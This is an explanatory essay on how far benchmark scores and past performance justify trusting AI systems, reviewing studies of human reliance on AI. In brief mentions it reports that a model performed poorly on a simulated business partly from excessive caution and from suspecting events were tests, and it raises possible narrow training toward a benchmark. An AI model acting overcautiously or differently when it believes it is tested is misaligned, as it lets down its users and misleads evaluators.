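A machine's score on one test may not predict its score on a similar one. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its result on Witness, a private benchmark that also uses interactive puzzles. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks the pattern fits training on a particular type of puzzle, although his test can't establish what Anthropic used. A crew that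 read only the ARC-AGI-3 result would have expected too much of Opus 5 on a similar task.

### Why the percentages are not on one scale

Each of the seven tests of Fable 5.2 has its own tasks and its own definition of success, so 74% on one and 41% on another don't show that the model is almost twice as good at the first kind of work. Putting the spread of the seven scores into the pooling formula would therefore give a result that means very little.

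The scoring rule alone can change a model's score substantially. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89% on OSWorld with partial credit and 55% when it must complete a task in full. These scores may describe much the same performance. If every task had five independent parts and the model got each part right 89% of the time, it would complete all five about 56% of the time (0.89⁵). The partial-credit score is the relevant one for someone who can easily repair a nearly finished job; otherwise, the full-completion score is.

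The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) has a stricter standard. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's, so usable but slightly worse work counts as a failure. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, but some of its work on the other 58.7% of projects may still have been useful.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a still less familiar measure. It puts the model in a game without explaining the rules or the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players:

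level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the total. A model could score 79% by finishing every level with about 12.5% more actions than the human, since 1/1.125² ≈ 0.79. It could also score 79% by matching the human on about four-fifths of the levels, by weight, and failing the rest. A teammate with this score could therefore be a little slow on every level or no help at all on some.

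The software around the model matters too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the two ways that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs models. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. With a "provider adapter", its hidden reasoning also carries over from one request to the next, and software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

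| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figures agree with ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz. The other two standard figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which puts Fable 5.2 slightly higher, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 in one column and lower in the other. The three models score nearly the same with the adapter but differ by up to 29 points without it.

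The standard setup makes it easier to compare models, while the adapter may be closer to how a company would use its own model, so neither column is the "true" score. But a team that reads about the 100% and then runs GPT-6.2 Astra with only its own notes is relying on a score from a different setup. As with the program whose staff quietly repaired its mistakes, the model and its support achieved the result together. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a user pays for. In the standard setup, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum.

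Benchmark designers often don't give users the information they need to account for these factors. *One Capability or Many?* cites a 2025 review in which only 53.4% of designers presented any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models.

General trust therefore has a real but limited basis. A user who knows nothing about a new task except that it suits language models should expect a strong model to beat a weak one. She shouldn't use the model's average to predict its success rate on that task, and when she is choosing among the leading models, a limited record of performance on the task itself is likely to be more useful than an overall ranking. *One Capability or Many?* describes a comparison that gives this some support, although it covered only ten models, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks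 built for particular occupations usually predicted results on GDPval, a test of professional work, at least as well as general benchmarks did.

Strictly task-specific trust is harder to justify. With correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, someone who ignores a model's results on other tasks before the first trial is discarding useful evidence.

### What people expect of an AI's abilities

Most users form an impression of a machine's abilities by trying a few things and noticing what works. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants estimated their own abilities, other people's and those of AI agents. They tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. They never fully developed a picture of each agent's strengths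 and weaknesses.

This starting assumption is close to what factor analysis finds, but people were wrong to keep it after their agent turned out to be better at some tasks than others.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use what they have seen a model get right or wrong to judge where else it will succeed. They call the rule behind these inferences the "human generalization function". The researchers collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks from two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench. The inferences were consistent enough for language-processing software to predict them.

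Vafa and colleagues then asked whether models perform well where people expect them to. They found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, especially when the stakes are high.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Questions people hand over | 60 | 90 |
| Correct among those | 57 (95%) | 76 (84%) |
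| Total if a mistake costs 1 point | 54 | 62 |
| Total if a mistake costs 9 points | 30 | −50 |

Each correct answer earns one point. The weaker model fails where people expect it to, so they keep most of those questions for themselves. The stronger model impresses them, so they hand over nearly every question, including some it unexpectedly gets wrong. The stronger model is still the better choice if each mistake loses only one point. But if each mistake loses nine, handing over a question is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right, and people's extra confidence in the stronger model leads to heavy losses.

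GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models have little trouble with the study's questions. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scores 96% on GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Even if each mistake lost them nine points, people could hand over all those questions and come out ahead on average. But users don't get better at predicting where a model will fail just because the model improves, so the problem has presumably moved to harder work, such as freelance projects and legal assignments, where models still fail often and each failure does more harm.

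### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

People guess badly partly because they judge machines by what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this projection in *Human Learning about AI*. A person who can't solve an easy sum probably can't solve a difficult one, so people treat an AI's failure at something easy as strong evidence that it is incompetent, and its success at something hard as strong evidence that it is good at everything. But how hard a task is for humans may have little to do with how hard it is for an AI.

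A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students correctly answer 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, while weak students correctly answer 70% and 20%. Now suppose an AI is also equally likely to be strong or weak, but its mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find a question. A strong AI correctly answers 84% of both easy and hard questions, and a weak one 45%, the same averages as for the students.

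| Evidence | Chance that the student is strong | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 6% | 23% |
| Fails a hard question | 27% | 23% |
| Answers an easy question | 58% | 65% |
| Answers a hard question | 78% | 65% |

Someone who judged the AI as if it were a student would think it very unlikely to be strong after one silly mistake, when the chance was still nearly one in four. After one brilliant answer, they would be too confident that it was strong.

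Dreyfuss and Raux found in laboratory experiments that projection distorted people's beliefs about an AI and could lead them to make poor decisions about using it. In a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice, they compared unhelpful answers that resembled what a person might have said with answers that were equally uninformative but less like a human mistake. The less humanlike answers lowered parents' trust more and made them less likely to use the AI again. They warn that making an AI seem more human can backfire, because it encourages people to apply human standards of difficulty to it.

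The example in the table is exaggerated, since most models do worse on many questions that people find hard. But current models still combine strengths and weaknesses that would be unusual in one person. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Yet Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, where it paid 40% more for its stock. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, attributes this to weak negotiating, excessive caution, trouble with memory and the model's suspicion that events were tests.

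Some older mismatches have largely disappeared. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although humans with no instructions could solve all its games. By November the best models scored 70% or more in the standard setup. It would have been a mistake in March to infer from the low scores that the models had a lasting inability to reason, or from their skill at mathematics that they could already play the games.

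### Mistakes at easy tasks

If people assume that a machine is reliable on easy tasks, they will check its work only on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, tested whether that is a good policy. They compared 32 models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and converting information between formats. They rated each question by how difficult it is for people, which for addition meant counting how many times a person has to carry a digit.

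Models generally did better on questions people find easier, but the researchers found no level of difficulty at which even the strongest models were free of errors. Making models larger and training them to follow instructions improved their results mainly on hard questions. It also made them more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, whereas earlier models often avoided the question or gave an obviously useless reply. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, including on easy questions.

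A few errors on easy jobs can do more damage than many errors on hard ones if nobody looks for them. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 easy jobs with an error rate of 2% and 100 hard jobs with an error rate of 30%. Its user checks all the hard jobs and catches nine errors in ten, but doesn't check the easy jobs. She misses 3 errors on the hard jobs and all 20 on the easy ones.

These results are more dated than the others, because the newest models in the study are from 2023 and today's models rarely fail at addition or anagrams. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, argues that AI's unevenness no longer consists mainly of simple errors and invented facts. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull,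 the second was childish, and the model detected neither problem. The model also wrote a research paper that Mollick thinks is close to a real contribution, but the paper was 182 pages long because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

These are one user's impressions, although he is experienced and gave the model difficult work. If he is right, the risk that Zhou and colleagues identified has changed form. A user can catch a wrong sum with a calculator, but judging whether a 182-page paper sustains its argument takes an expert several hours, and Mollick admits that no human has fully checked his.

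### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

Mollick also worked on the best-known experiment on AI's uneven abilities at work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that an AI can and can't do well. They call it jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

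One group had 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all about inventing and launching a new shoe. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. The other group had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The interviews included details that changed the answer the spreadsheet seemed to give, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right conclusion, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction.

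The introduction did not keep consultants from relying on bad advice, and may have made them more confident in it. AI also made the recommendations better written, even when they were wrong. A manager reading a wrong recommendation would have seen a well-argued document, with no sign that GPT-4 had overlooked something in the interviews.

The researchers chose the brand problem because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the experiment can't show how many of a consultant's ordinary tasks GPT-4 would also fail. The gains and losses were measured in different units, so they can't be added up to determine whether using AI for everything would have helped overall. Current models also have different limits from GPT-4. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are built for work like combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, so they are unlikely to fail at the brand problem. To find a task on which AI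 would mislead today's consultants, researchers would need something harder, and its correct answer might also be harder to establish.

The consultants' error is a problem for both sides of the dispute. They could have formed a good opinion of GPT-4 from the shoe tasks, and trusting it generally on that basis would have misled them about the brands. But judging the brand problem as a separate task would not have been enough, because it looked like other business analysis and they had no reason to expect GPT-4 to struggle with the detail that made it hard. They needed GPT-4's record on cases where one source of information corrects another. A firm could have compiled that record in an afternoon by giving GPT-4 a few old cases whose answers the firm already knew.

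## Whether task-level information improves reliance

A record of GPT-4's weaknesses would have helped the consultants only if they remembered it and acted on it. Advice to trust a machine task by task is useful only if people can do both. Researchers have tested this by letting people discover a machine's weaknesses for themselves, telling them about the weaknesses, or teaching them before the work began, and then measuring how well they used the machine.

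### Which patterns of errors people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran an online game in which workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Pressing a "compute" button gave the right answer but earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The game assigned defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

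In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object that combined two particular features, such as being small and being a circle, and was right about all the others. Workers gradually learned rules like this. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and later realised that colour made no difference. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Workers earned less when Marvin had two separate weaknesses, such as red squares and small circles, and they generally did worse when the objects had more features.

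Workers found irregular errors even harder to learn. They still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. But when it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the right choice stayed near 50%, perhaps partly because they had little to gain. Even someone who knew the rule would have earned an average of only 1 cent for accepting a recommendation on an object outside it (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors on those objects. The study probably overstates how well people learn, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, and some of the discarded workers may have tried to learn and failed.

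One machine can thus be a better teammate than another with the same accuracy. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may even be a better partner than a more capable one. In the programme's user study, players worked with AIs that had been given deliberate faults. One AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could draw the enemy out of that corner, so knowing a weakness helped them prevent failures as well as decide when to take over.

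A general-purpose language model's weaknesses rarely fit a two-feature rule, and they probably resemble Marvin's irregular errors more than its regular ones. There is little evidence on this. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

### Telling people about weak spots

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the effect of telling people about an AI's weaknesses instead of leaving them to discover these themselves. In the study, 225 online workers identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a note whenever an item was of a type the AI did badly on. The note might give the model's accuracy on that type, for instance only 20%.

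The researchers scripted the AI's answers. Each participant saw 30 items, and the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one group where it was weak, and one of the five in the other. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although participants had been led to expect 90%.

People with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people working alone on two of the three tasks, but they did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the average scores. On the bird task, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which was also better than the AI. On the hotel review task, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI. On the satellite image task, where people scored about 90% alone, help made no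 significant difference.

The notes worked as intended for two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. With hotel reviews, people improved on the ordinary items, where they followed the AI more, but did no better on the groups where the AI was weak.

Participants could have done much better without any skill at judging reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives 80% accuracy. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer whenever a note appeared would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. They recommend that such descriptions be simple, cover only common or serious weaknesses, and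 make clear what the user should do.

### Lessons before the work begins

Training lets people practise what to do. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for preparing such training automatically. The method first records how people perform alone and when they choose to use an AI's answer. It then searches for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do. A language model writes a rule describing each group, and each rule becomes a lesson. The learner tries an example, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the rule, the success rates and more examples.

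The lessons were tested on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3.5 was the AI for the exam questions. When a case fitted a rule, some participants also saw a recommendation about whether to use the AI.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
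| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, to 82.6%. Everyone had already seen a card listing the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62% with one to four, so the lessons added something that the written figures had not. The contribution of the rules is less clear. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but no rules, scored 80.4%. That was not significantly better than having no lessons, but with 50 people in each group, the experiment was also too small to distinguish it reliably from 82.6%, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

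With exam questions, the lessons made no difference. There was a five-point drop when participants received recommendations without lessons, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons added little because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants and its explanations often expressed uncertainty.

These experiments involve single answers that a person can accept or reject. An AI agent working on a project for hours makes many choices its user never sees. A rule about which projects to hand over may still help, but the user can't use it to decide which of those choices to check.

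### Disclosing errors and showing confidence

A machine's makers can also publish its error rates, but the usual figures may not be the ones users need. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with an automated aid. Half of the images contained a mine, and the aid classified 83% of the images correctly on either of its two settings. One setting gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines, while the other gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

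| False-alarm rate | Chance of a mine after an alarm | Chance of no mine without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 87% | 80% |
| 24% | 79% | 88% |

An operator deciding whether to believe the aid needs the chances in the table, which follow from the aid's error rates. The informed group learned only the false-alarm rate, and the wording of their script was misleading. They read that false alarms would occur on 24% or 12% "of the trials", which is twice the true figure because only half of the trials had no mine.

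Even so, the informed group said they trusted the aid more. They were about equally ready to report a mine on both settings, whereas the uninformed group reported mines more readily on the setting where the aid did. But disclosure did not help people distinguish mines from other objects, and it raised trust in an aid that wasn't helping. Once participants had some practice, they were right 84% of the time without the aid and 81% or 82% with it.

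A robot can also show how confident it is in each recommendation. This could reveal a doubtful case within a task the robot usually does well, which an average success rate can't do. But across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, neither showing an AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference to results. Mozannar and colleagues describe a more successful experiment, in which people predicted strangers' incomes and saw estimates of both the AI's confidence and their own. Perhaps seeing their own estimate helped because people can't easily decide whether to follow an AI that is 70% sure without knowing their own chance of being right.

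Design can keep trust specific without giving people any figures. Lopez and colleagues did this by giving each room of a simulated smart home its own voice, but it had no clear benefit for reliance. After the living-room automation began to fail, students who heard four voices used the other rooms' automation in about 35% of trials, much as before, while students who heard one voice increased their use from about 34% to 51%. The difference could be due to chance, and it does not suggest that more specific trust led people to make better use of reliable automation. The students also had little reason to use the automation, since they rated their confidence in setting the lights by hand above 90 out of 100 and faced no time pressure or penalty for mistakes.

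### When trust and reliance come apart

In the smart home study, the number of voices affected trust but not use. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, by contrast, the notes changed how people used the AI's answers to some items, but not how much they said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) studied this gap in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. After each judgement, an aid gave its answer, and the person could switch to it. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the people and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Reported trust did not change significantly in either group and did not differ between the groups.

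The researchers measured dependence as how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them. Dependence followed reliability, rising by about two percentage points per block in one group and falling by about three in the other. The difference between the groups was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

People could show this pattern without noticing that the aid's reliability changed. Suppose someone's first answer is right 75% of the time, and they switch in 60% of disagreements when that answer is wrong and 40% when it is right, because they feel less sure of wrong answers. With an aid that is 50% reliable, their first answer is wrong in a quarter of disagreements, so they switch 45% of the time. With a perfect aid, it is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch 60% of the time, 15 points more, although they have learned nothing about the aid.

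Reliance can also persist after a machine has performed badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had people interact with a robot in an ordinary task, then simulated a fire with an alarm and artificial smoke. People followed the robot's directions even after seeing it perform badly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that only mistakes during the emergency itself deterred people from following the robot, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

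The researchers considered several explanations. Participants may have known that they weren't in real danger, felt they should be polite, or thought the experiment required them to follow the robot. They may also have seen the emergency as a new task and assumed that someone had built the robot for it. If so, they were distinguishing between tasks, as the task-specific view recommends, but they had no good reason to expect the robot to do better in the emergency. Knowing a machine's record on one task protects people in another only if they see that the record applies there.

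A firm that asks staff how much they trust an AI could therefore easily misjudge whether its training works. It would learn more by counting how often staff accept the AI's wrong answers and reject its right ones.

### Who is better at the task

Good information about a machine can't help much if the person has nothing to add. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with an AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They reported the differences in Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

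| Experiments | Human–AI team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |

Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task, but not if they are bad at it. For example, people judged the hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time and the AI 73%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 48% of reviews, and the AI is right in 69% of those disagreements. A person whose own judgement is barely better than chance would therefore have to pick the right side in more than 69% of disagreements to improve on the AI.

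This matters more as AI improves, because the AI will be better than the person on more tasks. A team may then do better by dividing the work than by having a person review every answer. Only three of the experiments tested a fixed division of subtasks, and their average gain of 0.22 was not significant. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, such as a search in which a robot enters a burning room and a firefighter interprets its pictures.

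### What fine-grained trust costs

One objection to relying on task-level information is that people have limited attention. A firefighter in a smoke-filled corridor can't consult a table of success rates. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which more detail about a model made people worse at detecting its errors, and warn that people start to ignore alerts that appear constantly. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, recommendations without lessons added about six seconds to each exam question and may have lowered accuracy.

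But people who had taken the lessons were more accurate than people who had not, and they spent less time on each traffic-light image (5.9 seconds versus 7.8). The objection therefore applies mainly to information that people have to read while working. Learning a few rules in advance may save attention, because the user no longer has to think through every case from scratch.

Such rules also go out of date. Suppose an AI is wrong about 20 cases in 100, all of a kind that its users know to check, so they catch every error. An update then cuts the errors to 10, but five of them are of a kind that users have learned not to check. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the team's falls from 100% to 95%. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues for updates that stay compatible with users' expectations. Developers can measure this compatibility as the share of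 cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right, which here is 75 out of 80, or 94%. Users of language models face this problem in practice, since a new model can be better at most tasks and worse at a few, as Claude Fable 5.2 was.

### Aiming for enough trust

If working out exactly how much to trust a teammate takes too much effort, people could aim for trust that is good enough. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for teams of people and robots. "Satisficing" means accepting an option that meets a minimum standard. Each team member estimates a teammate's capability, predictability and integrity, and the team goes ahead when the relevant estimates reach the level the task requires.

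In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) develop the idea into a plan for whole missions. The trust a robot needs depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work by itself, while an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control to a person. When trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining itself, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. When trust is too high, a teammate can warn of the robot's limits.

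This reduces how much people have to know. In Bansal and colleagues' game, a worker only needed to decide whether Marvin was more than 80% reliable on blue squares, not whether it was 95% or 99% reliable. In the rescue example, if every job required an 80% success rate, the crew would need to single out only the debris. If finding survivors required 95%, the crew would need to single out that job too, because the robot succeeds at it 90% of the time.

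The proposal is still a framework, and nobody has yet shown that teams using it perform better. It is also weak if "enough" trust means enough for people to cooperate, because the people who followed Robinette's robot towards a blocked room trusted it that much. An apology or a reassuring explanation can raise trust above a threshold without making the robot more competent, so the threshold has to apply to the evidence of competence as well as to people's attitudes.

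### How much a team can gain

A team can estimate in advance what a warning about one weak task is worth:

gain = share of jobs × (success of the alternative − success of the machine) × share of those jobs that people take back.

Suppose the rescue crew has been giving the robot every job, although the crew's own success rate at clearing debris is 20 percentage points higher. On a clearance mission, where debris makes up 60% of the jobs, a warning about this weakness raises overall success by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points if everyone follows it, and by 6 points if people follow it half the time. On a search mission, where debris makes up 10% of the jobs, the gain is at most 2 points. If the slabs are too heavy for people to move, the warning doesn't help unless the crew can send another machine or change the conditions. The crew should therefore spend its limited training time on weaknesses that come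 up often or do serious harm, and for which it has a better alternative.

The calculation covers only known weaknesses. Listing them can also make people rely more on the machine for everything else, as the notes about hotel reviews apparently did. That was the right response in the experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on the reviews without a note. But if nobody has mapped an AI agent's weaknesses, a task may lack a warning only because nobody has tested the agent on it.
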